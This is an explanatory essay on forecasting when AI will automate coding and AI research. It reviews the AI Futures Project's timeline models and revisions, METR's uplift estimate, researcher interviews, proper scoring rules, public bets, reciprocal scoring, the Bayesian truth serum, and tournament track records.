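In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. One of the timeline models behind it extrapolated METR's horizon, but gave considerable weight to a version in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. One argument for this speed-up is that someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one hour to two may require learning to plan. Another is that an AI that could handle tasks of any length, as people more or less can, would have an infinite horizon.

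In June 2025, titotal, who later found the error in LEAP's scenario question, published a long critique of these models. One of the main objections was that the accelerating curve made the present state of AI almost irrelevant to the date. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is 10% shorter, n doublings take

10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This never exceeds 10T, however large n is. If T is four months, AI would therefore reach an infinite horizon within 40 months from any starting point.

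| Horizon today | Months to a work-year, doublings constant | Months to a work-year, doublings shortening |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 28 | 21 |
| About 1 minute | 68 | 33 |
| About 50 microseconds | 148 | 39 |

A forecaster who uses the last column is claiming that a machine that can barely do anything will be able to do a year's work just over three years later. That is implausible, so the date must come mainly from the assumption that doublings shorten and from the choice of 10%. Titotal also complained that the accelerating curve fitted METR's past measurements badly.

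Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and paid a $500 bounty, but they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and challenged others to build a better model. Their reply is a fair defence of publishing a rough model, but it doesn't answer the objection about the curve, because someone who didn't already expect rapid acceleration had little reason to expect it after reading the model.

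### A year of revisions

The group replaced the model at the end of 2025 and has published its parameters, and its reasons for changing them, several times since. The main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These are the authors' median dates for it:

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
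|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Because of new models and a revised METR trend, Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required, at 80% success, from three years to one because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him.

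We can estimate how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. From a starting horizon of 1.5 hours, roughly the 80% figure at the time, three work-years are twelve doublings away. Cutting 1.5 months from each doubling shortens the timeline by 18 months, and lowering the requirement from three work-years to one shortens it by another six. His published median moved by about a year and a half, but the full model also allows for AI speeding up research. So most of the estimated change rested on measurements, and the rest on a personal judgement that others can't check.

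By August the group had come to share some of titotal's doubts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that disagreement over how much the trend accelerates could produce vastly different dates. They now gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolated the uplift minus 1.

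The simple version of the model needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. His published median is half a year earlier, partly because the doubling time shortens in the full model.

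This method is much less sensitive to how much uplift an Automated Coder is assumed to need. Setting it at 32, as in the full model's median case, would move the date by only three and a half months. But today's uplift is hard to estimate. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic employees' estimates had a geometric mean of 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2.

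His doubling time has even weaker support. The Anthropic surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling every two months. The authors lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model. The 1.25 is a median among staff selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean, so the two may not be comparable. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose "subjective sense" was that uplift was growing more slowly.

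### What the authors add to the output

All three adjusted the model's forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo stayed closest to the model in August, moving the date one month earlier with slightly more confidence. One reason was that AI progress seemed to be running at about 75% of the speed in AI 2027, which pointed to a similar year. Lifland moved his date later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had also chosen a later date than the 2025 model, which put superhuman coders in December 2028 when his median was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Halstead found the model overconfident and cut its 70% chance by January 2030 to 60%.

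These adjustments hardly affect the early end of the forecasts. All three authors gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by some point in the first half of 2027. But Kokotajlo's forecast reached 90% in April 2030, Halstead's in January 2050 and Lifland's in October 2070. The late end depends more on each author's parameters and trust in the model than on the equations they share.

The August post also cleared up a misunderstanding among the authors. They had never settled whether they were forecasting what would happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down, and some had assumed one while their documentation implied the other. They chose to forecast what would happen without a deliberate slowdown. Even professional forecasters, then, had been unsure what their own question meant, much like the survey respondents who misread FAOL.

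### A result the model had nearly ruled out

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tests was about twice as fast as in earlier years, though they wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

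Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. In August, even under Kokotajlo's settings, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which they define roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this an even chance of happening by about the end of 2028, and Lifland by around 2030.

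They tried several ways of turning METR's estimate into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of the August model that show a 1.7-times speed-up in November | February 2027 |

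For the last method, Lifland and colleagues ran the August model many times with different parameters and discarded every run that disagreed with METR. This is sensible if the model is basically sound and the true parameters are among the unusual ones. But the model had given less than a 4% chance to what happened, so the model itself may be wrong, in which case the surviving runs are a poor guide to the future. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. The earliest date in the table comes from this model that had just failed, although the simpler methods don't depend on it in the same way.

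The estimate also relies on the middle of METR's range. At the bottom of that range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra, AI's speed-up would be about 1.24. That would be no surprise, since Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Outsiders can't do much to narrow METR's range, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

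Mowshowitz put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asked why so many people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. One answer is that companies have reasons to exaggerate how fast they are moving, so a report from visitors is more credible than a press release. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, as critics quoted by Mother Jones pointed out, which makes its report less credible than it would otherwise be.

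Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepted that AI was speeding up AI research but objected to the next step in Lifland and colleagues' model. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive work, which their model treats as one more research milestone after the Superhuman AI Researcher. People with long timelines usually think that AI will need data from other fields, which faster AI research doesn't supply. METR had measured nothing that bears on this, so Tadepalli saw no reason for those people to change their minds. He could tell exactly where he disagreed because Lifland and colleagues had published this step as well as the date.

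### Choosing parameters to reach a date

A model can also be a social signal. A website with sliders and probability curves makes a forecaster look rigorous, and she can choose the parameters after deciding what answer she wants. This would be easy to do with the simple uplift model. Every row below starts in August 2026 and requires an uplift of 20.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
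|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 3.8 months | December 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 months | January 2030 |

Each row is defensible. The first is based on Anthropic's surveys, taken more or less at face value, while the last uses the top of METR's measured range and a doubling time only slightly slower than Kokotajlo's. A founder who wanted 2027 and a professor who wanted 2030 could both get their date without entering a number that looks dishonest. They could also do so honestly, since a person who already believes in 2030 will probably find the evidence for a low uplift more convincing.

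In a footnote to the August post, the AI Futures Project conceded that its members might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing parameters. They tried not to look at the results first, although Lifland did see the simple model's output before setting his uplift parameters. This possible bias also weakens Kokotajlo's argument that he could be more confident because time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. The same few people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they knew what dates they had published in April.

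The AI Futures forecasters' record counts against the idea that they simply tune their model to defend a brand. At the end of 2025 they were publishing medians of late 2029 and early 2032, which was embarrassing for a group known for a scenario called AI 2027, and they gave reasons when they moved the dates earlier again. They may still share assumptions that none of them thinks to question. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored the timeline forecast for AI 2027, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters expected. People outside the core group can evidently reach very different numbers using much the same framework.

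Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test influential AI models the way they test climate and economic models, by challenging the central assumptions and publishing how far the date moves when each one changes. They also want the testers to be independent of the organisations whose future is in question. A simple check would be to have several people set the parameters from the same evidence before anyone sees a date. If their dates differed by decades, readers would know that the model's date depends mostly on who sets the parameters.

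Social influence can also enter the parameters openly. In April, the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to the fact that some researchers it respects at AI companies kept predicting, in private as well as in public, that AI would soon automate AI research. Their saying so in private is modest evidence that they mean it, although they could still be signalling to a well-known forecaster. People can also state a number without having a settled view. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the post, *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), placed his own timelines between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at his numbers more closely and found that he was near Lifland. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

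### Twenty-five researchers on automating AI research

Most researchers have never set the parameters of a model like this, but many have a view of how AI would come to do their jobs. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. All spoke anonymously and could review their quotes before publication.

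The sample leans towards people who already take the subject seriously. The team invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven took part. It found some through papers on self-improving AI and others at relevant workshops. It recruited ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants, whom it asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. The interviewers also supplied definitions. For example, they defined an "intelligence explosion" as AI building better AI until the process no longer needs people.

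Seventeen participants described a similar pathway. At first, AI speeds up researchers who still direct and check everything. It then handles parts of a project by itself while people choose the direction, and eventually it runs whole research cycles. One participant from a frontier company expected a model that was very good at coding to need only a little more work to become good at machine-learning research. In four interviews, participants suggested, without being asked, tracking the length of task that AI can complete.

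Field and colleagues found that participants agreed on the pathway but disagreed on when automation would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The pathway is a model of sorts, since it requires AI to code well before it can run whole research cycles. But it doesn't specify how long the steps take, so a participant can accept every step and expect the whole pathway to take three years or thirty.

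A forecaster couldn't use the few numbers in the interviews to tell when one stage had given way to the next. One participant expected AI to make coding five times as fast in the first stage, and described the second as working at "three to five times my speed". The second figure is no higher than the first, though he may have meant coding in one case and research as a whole in the other.

Participants also disagreed about whether outsiders could watch it happen. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that could do AI research for internal use, mainly to stay ahead of competitors and save scarce computing power. A fifth expected companies to release it, and the others thought it would depend on the company or the government. A start-up founder thought secrecy was unlikely because companies have to show investors growing revenue. If the first group is right,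 outsiders who want to estimate uplift or its doubling time will increasingly depend on what companies choose to publish.

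## Can rewards draw out honest forecasts of distant events?

An expert who adjusts her AI timeline to please an audience, or makes one up, usually loses nothing by it. Rewording a question or breaking it into parts may reveal this, but it gives her no reason to be honest. Paying her might, if she earns the most by reporting what she believes. Researchers know how to design such payments for forecasts of next month's oil price, but they have had much less success with events decades away.

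### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an expert believes there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 and is deciding what probability to report.

| She reports | Score if AGI arrives by 2035 | Score if it doesn't | Score she expects |
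|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

She does best by reporting 40%. The same holds for any belief p and report r, because the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when she reports her belief. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The unsquared error lacks this property and would make 0% her best report.

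The term (r − p)² also appeared in the formula for an expert under social pressure, where it stood for her discomfort at misstating her view. A Brier payment gives that term more weight. The expert who believed 40%, but whose listeners found 10% respectable, reported 25%. If a payment multiplies the term's weight by nine, she will report (9 × 40 + 10) / 10 = 37%.

Rewarding experts enough to draw out honest forecasts could take a lot of money. If a researcher pays a professor $1,000 minus $1,000 times her Brier score (the squared error of her forecast), reporting 25% when she believes 40% costs her only $22.50 on average. She might gladly give that up to avoid looking like a crank.

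The result also assumes that she cares only about her average payment. A prize for the best score breaks this assumption. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the forecasting site GJ Open ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd. Someone who wants first place has a reason to exaggerate, as did the economists who competed for publicity.

### Payments that come late or lose their value

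If the question is about AGI by 2050, the expert has to wait 24 years for her money. At 5% interest, $22.50 in 2050 is worth about $7 today, and she may not live to collect it. The delay weakens the incentive, but 40% is still her best answer. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) notes that under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast is the best answer even if there is only a small chance that anyone will ever score it.

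A dispute about whether AGI has arrived does more damage. The expert then earns most by forecasting the judges' verdict, as LEAP's panellists do.

Money may also be worth more in some of the futures she is forecasting than in others. Suppose she thinks AGI will make everything so cheap that a dollar is worth only w times as much to her if it arrives. She will then choose r to minimise

wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

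which gives r = wp / (wp + 1 − p). If she believes 40% and w is one half, she should report 25%. Nobody has put any social pressure on her, yet she gives the same answer as the expert who was afraid of looking odd. If she thinks AGI will probably kill everyone, w is close to zero and so is her best report. Lehmann gives the more familiar example of an employee whose firm asks her how likely it is to go bankrupt. If the firm will pay her only after the quarter ends, she should say there is no risk, because she can't collect if she is wrong.

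The distortion can also raise forecasts. A programmer who expects to lose his job to AGI might value a dollar twice as much if AGI arrives. With the same 40% belief, he does best to report 57%. Researchers can't correct for this without knowing what each respondent expects money to be worth.

### Bets on AI progress

A bet makes a claim costly without a research budget. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan announced one with Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI. ChatGPT had just earned a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and he thought enthusiasm about AI looked like mass hysteria. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, set out the terms:

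- By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may take each exam once.
- Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of them, and Caplan wins $500 if it doesn't.
- Caplan marks the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist if he thinks an exam or its marking was unfair.
- Barnett pays his $500 in advance.

Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan described his "no small dismay" at the result. He first suspected that the exam had leaked into the training data, but knowledgeable friends assured him that it hadn't. The two men don't appear to have settled the bet formally.

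In another bet, Barnett had taken the side of slower AI progress. In 2022 he and a colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, offered people with short timelines an even-odds bet that no more than one event on a list would happen by 1 January 2026. According to the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the list included a score above 80% on every task in MMLU (a test covering dozens of academic subjects) and a training run on hardware that would cost $1 billion. Barnett conceded in 2023 because he thought he would very probably lose.

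One of the bettors gave two reasons in a comment on the market page. His "AI timelines were simply too long", and he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones, which past trends already suggested AI would reach. The second reason limits what we can learn from the result, because a person with a sound view of AI can lose such a bet by misjudging a benchmark, as the designers of the Winograd schema test misjudged theirs.

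Both bets concerned exams and benchmarks, which won't make money worthless, so it didn't matter much who paid first. In a bet on AGI, the person who expects it would collect only if it arrived, when money might be worth little. The sceptic should therefore pay first, for example by handing over $500 today for a promise of $1,000 at the end of 2035 if AGI hasn't arrived by then. But this is also a nine-year loan at about 8% a year, so someone with high-interest credit-card debt might accept it without expecting AGI.

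### Betting to be seen

Even odds show only which side of 50% a bettor is on, and publicity blurs even that. Suppose someone stakes S dollars at even odds on an event with probability p, and values the attention at B dollars. She gains on average if (2p − 1)S + B is positive, which means that

p > 1/2 − B / 2S

If an even-odds bet of $500 also brings a forecaster attention worth $300 to her, she should take it if she believes the event is more than 20% likely. At a stake of $50,000, the same attention lowers the threshold only from 50% to 49.7%. A large bet is therefore better evidence of belief, if it is also large for the person making it.

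In 2022 a group of sceptics offered Elon Musk a $500,000 bet on AGI. Fortune (2022) published their complaint that he hadn't replied and their demand that he "stand up and take the bet" if he believed what he said. They admitted the sum was trivial to him. If his fortune was about $200 billion, the stake was like 25 cents to someone with $100,000. He could have accepted without believing his forecast, or believed it and still not wanted to give his critics the attention.

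A lost bet can also be misleading. After losing a bet to Caplan about unemployment, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that the end of a public bet becomes about "the relative status of the people in question". A reader quoted the remark under a post by Caplan (2016), and another pointed out that Cowen had claimed only a better than 9% chance of being right. Someone who accepts long odds expects to lose most of the time, but onlookers will remember who lost. Caplan had won 24 bets in a row before Barnett challenged him, according to Barnett in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. By April 2023, almost six years before the deadline of the bet with Barnett, The Guardian was contrasting that record with ChatGPT in the headline of *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023).

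### Paying people to predict one another

Researchers can avoid waiting for the event by scoring a forecast against other forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two groups that don't communicate and paying each person for predicting the other group's median. The organisers can pay everyone within days, even if the question is about 2050.

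The hope is that forecasters will still report what they believe. If I expect the other group to study the question carefully and answer honestly, my best guess at their answer is my own best guess at the truth. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without talking.

But it isn't the only such answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all name the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could agree on zero without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no forecaster gains by being the only one to change their answer. This remains true only of 500 million if everyone knows that one forecaster always does the modelling, and believes that anyone who does it will reach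 the same number. For a disputed question such as the date of AGI, the second condition plainly fails.

### The two experiments

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and COVID-19 cases in India. They told one group that the five most accurate forecasters would win $100 each. A second group competed for the same prizes by trying to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter.

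| Basis of the prizes | Typical error, best estimate only | Typical error, whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The errors are standardised, and lower is better. Scoring against superforecasters did about as well as scoring against reality on the main measure, slightly worse on the other, and clearly better than the lottery on both.

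This is encouraging, but the experiment was an easy test of reciprocal scoring. Lehmann points out that the method is supposed to work between similar groups, whereas these participants were predicting a separate panel that they may have considered much more accurate than themselves. The instructions also told participants that the best way to match the superforecasters was to be as accurate as possible, and participants may have tried harder simply because someone was going to mark their work. The superforecasters were also competing for a prize based on the real outcomes, which tied their forecasts to reality. No panel forecasting AGI in 2050 can have that incentive in time.

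The questions also carried no social risk, since nobody looks foolish for expecting a warm day in Sydney. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the method brings out forecasts that people would prefer to hide.

The second experiment used a question that nobody can settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year under each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. They earned more the closer their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

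Teams can agree and still be wrong. We can check only their forecasts that assumed no new policy. The median forecast for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Forecasters paid for accuracy might have missed this too, but these teams couldn't tell from their agreement that they were wrong.

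### When the other group follows a convention

Lehmann describes schemes that pay people just for matching each other's answers as disguised "guessing games" about majority opinion. In his example, two people win if they give a picture the same label. One recognises an Iberian lynx, but to win she should write "lynx", because the other person probably can't tell which kind of lynx it is.

Reciprocal scoring asks for the group's median instead of a single matching answer, which helps if the median is wiser than most individuals. It doesn't help a forecaster who thinks the other group is wrong. Karger and colleagues model someone who dislikes being far from the truth and also loses money for being far from the others. Apart from the cost of her effort, she minimises

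α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)²

where f is her forecast, θ (theta) is the truth, m is the others' average, α (alpha) is how much she cares about the truth and π stands for the size of the prize. This has the same form as the formula for social pressure, with the other group's answer in place of the respectable figure and π/α in place of λ. If she believes 40%, expects the others to say 10% and has π three times as large as α, she will report 17.5%. A bigger prize moves her even closer to 10%.

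In the model, the two terms don't conflict because each forecaster starts with no opinion and makes only random errors in her research, so she expects the others' average to equal her own estimate. The assumption that she starts with no opinion fails when forecasters already know what people in their field usually say, as AI researchers do about AGI. If both groups have accepted the view that AGI is decades away, or that it will be here by 2028, the method rewards them for repeating it.

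Even among the strong forecasters in the COVID-19 tournament, seven of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. Seven also said they had treated their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate". The average difference from their beliefs was only about 15%, but they had no reputation to protect on the question.

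Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it, so a team member can safely use it in a forecast. Large teams are a good remedy for hidden facts, but they won't remove a convention, which everyone already knows.

A more elaborate version has the same weakness. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market that may close at random after any forecast and pays nearly everyone based on how their forecasts compare with the final one. The last forecaster should know the most because she has seen all the earlier forecasts, but if everyone before her followed a convention, she has mostly seen that convention repeated.

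Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such scores a "silver standard" and urge caution in using them. They propose asking each person for her own forecast and her prediction of the other group's. This would be useful for AI timelines whether or not anyone is paid, because an expert who says 40% for herself and 10% for the others at least knows that she disagrees with them.

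### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of MIT tried to solve the problem of conventional answers in 2004 by rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In his method, the Bayesian truth serum, each respondent picks an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will pick each one. An answer's information score is

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

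Suppose 40% of experts say AGI will arrive before 2035, but on average they predicted that 25% would say so. Each expert who gave the early date scores ln(40/25) = 0.47, while each who gave a later date scores ln(60/75) = −0.22. The early date scores higher, although most experts rejected it, because more of them chose it than predicted.

The full score adds a second part that penalizes inaccurate predictions. If the actual split is 40–60, an expert who predicted it exactly loses nothing, one who predicted 25–75 loses 0.05, and one who predicted 10–90 loses 0.31.

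The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Suppose experts who expect AGI before 2035 predict that 40% of respondents will agree, while the rest predict 18%, and everyone is aware of this pattern. Each expert can then work out roughly what to expect from either answer. (The average here is a geometric mean, which gives extra weight to low predictions.)

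| What the expert believes | Expected score for "before 2035" | Expected score for "later" |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 0.48 | −0.19 |
| Later | −0.14 | 0.06 |

Experts who believe in the early date and those who don't both expect to score highest by being honest. Those who believe in it think the others underestimate how many people share their belief.

For this to work, the survey needs many respondents who expect each other to be honest. They also need to share the same background beliefs, so that their predictions differ only because their own opinions do. *Eliciting health beliefs* adds that the extra prediction makes the survey harder and less transparent for respondents. Few could check for themselves that the method rewards honesty, so most have to take the researcher's word for it.

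This method suits AI researchers poorly because they can look up their colleagues' answers. If everyone has read that 40% expect AGI before 2035 and predicts 40%, every answer scores ln(40/40) = 0 and honest answers score no higher than dishonest ones. And if many founders suddenly say "before 2035" to impress investors, that answer will be more common than predicted, so the formula will reward it.

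### What the truth serum has done so far

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on small lies. Participants flipped a coin in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. Without the truth serum, 43% of the reported flips were tails. With it, the share rose to 47%, closing more than half the gap to the 50% that honest reports would give.

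A convincing bluff about detecting lies might have worked as well as the formula. Frank and colleagues told the second group that an algorithm from MIT researchers could detect truth-telling, and offered a bonus to the top-scoring third of respondents. They didn't explain how the algorithm worked or show people their scores. In a similar experiment with dice, showing people their scores did not work significantly better than just announcing the algorithm.

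Researchers have also used the method to study misconduct. In *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia*, 31% of PhD candidates admitted to gift authorship, which means listing an author who didn't earn it. They guessed that 40% of their colleagues had done it, and that only 42% of those would admit it. Dividing 31% by 42% gives a third estimate of about 73%. Nobody knows which figure is closest to the truth, and the highest depends on the candidates' guess about how honest their colleagues would be.

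Researchers could easily be asked the same two questions about timelines. If 20% say they expect AGI within ten years, and researchers guess that half of those who expect it would admit it, the implied share who expect it is 40%. But researchers could misjudge how willing their colleagues are to admit it.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of AI timelines that uses the truth serum. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page lists projects on art, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. In the survey on machine consciousness, which came fairly close, researchers guessed their colleagues' median forecast rather than the share who would give each answer. After reviewing more than 25 methods of this kind, Lehmann concluded that the evidence for them was "sparse and weak" and that he couldn't yet recommend them for policy or business.

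### Questions that resolve soon

Researchers can still pay for accuracy on questions that will be answered in a year or two. Asking whether AGI will arrive next year doesn't help much, because misreporting barely reduces the expected payment. Under the $1,000 contract, an expert who believes the probability is 5% but reports 0.5% loses only about $2 on average. The questions have to be about near-term events that people with different AGI timelines would forecast differently.

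The expert who thought fast and slow progress equally likely gave AGI by 2035 a 70% chance if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. Suppose she also gives AI an 80% chance of passing some test by the end of 2027 if progress is fast and 40% if it is slow. If AI passes, her probability that progress is fast rises to two thirds, and her forecast for AGI by 2035 rises from 40% to 50%. If AI fails, her forecast falls to 25%. She learns something from one test, but far from enough to settle whether AGI will arrive by 2035.

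Her forecast would rise to about 66% if four tests were passed and each was separate evidence. Four coding benchmarks probably aren't separate evidence, since one better model can pass them all. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore look for early signs that are strongly related to the distant outcome but only weakly related to one another.

Good scores on near-term questions may identify people who understand the present state of AI, but they can't settle a disagreement like the one between Carla and David, because both would receive the same score for their forecasts of automated AI research whatever happened.

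Paying an expert for honest answers about 2027 doesn't make her answer about 2050 honest. She can collect the money and still choose her 2050 forecast to suit her audience. An interviewer can make this harder by asking her in advance how that forecast would change if AI passed a particular test, and recording her answer. If AI then passes the test and she doesn't change her forecast, she has to explain why.

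## Does reasoning from an explicit model make AI forecasts more accurate?

Getting an expert to explain her model could make her forecast more sincere without making it more accurate. Suppose an executive privately gives AI a 10% chance of passing a hard test within a year but tells investors 40%. If AI passes, his public forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better), while his private one would have got 0.81. An interviewer who persuaded him to report his real belief would have made his forecast less accurate. If AI fails, the private forecast scores 0.01 and the public one 0.16.

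A good track record therefore doesn't show that a forecaster was honest. AI has progressed faster than many forecasts predicted in recent years, which makes anyone who exaggerated look more accurate, whatever their reasons. Track records can still show how well surveys, panels and detailed scenarios have predicted progress. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, but enough questions now have answers to draw some conclusions.

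### Milestones from the researcher surveys

ESPAI's dates are hard to judge right or wrong because each is the date by which a milestone has only a 50% chance of being reached. If the dates are well calibrated, about half the milestones should arrive before their dates and half after, so one early arrival is weak evidence about the forecasts' accuracy.

In the 2016 round, the forecast dates were 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing high-school essays and 2027 for driving trucks. The translation date seems about right for widely spoken languages. The essay date looks roughly three years too late, since GPT-4 got an A on Caplan's economics exam in spring 2023 and a school essay is presumably no harder. The truck-driving date has not arrived yet.

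The 2023 round may have been much less accurate on mathematics. Respondents expected AI to produce theorems worthy of a top journal in 2045. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who predicted in January 2026 that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided she had been wrong, but when she checked, this was less clear than she had assumed. Even if she wasn't clearly wrong, AI's progress by 2026 makes 2045 look very late.

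Forecasts that moved later between survey rounds don't necessarily show the opposite error, that researchers had been too optimistic. Grace and colleagues found that the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later since 2016, but the fitted curves start on the day of the survey, so they can't give a date in the past. If respondents in 2016 expected a feat in 2021 and it arrived in 2020, the curve fitted to the 2023 answers would still put it after 2023, and the forecast would appear to have slipped. AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks in its October 2023 survey, including writing a good history essay, whether or not AI could already do them.

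### The 2022 tournament

Shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, so participants had a reason to explain themselves. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what then happened in AI:

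| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

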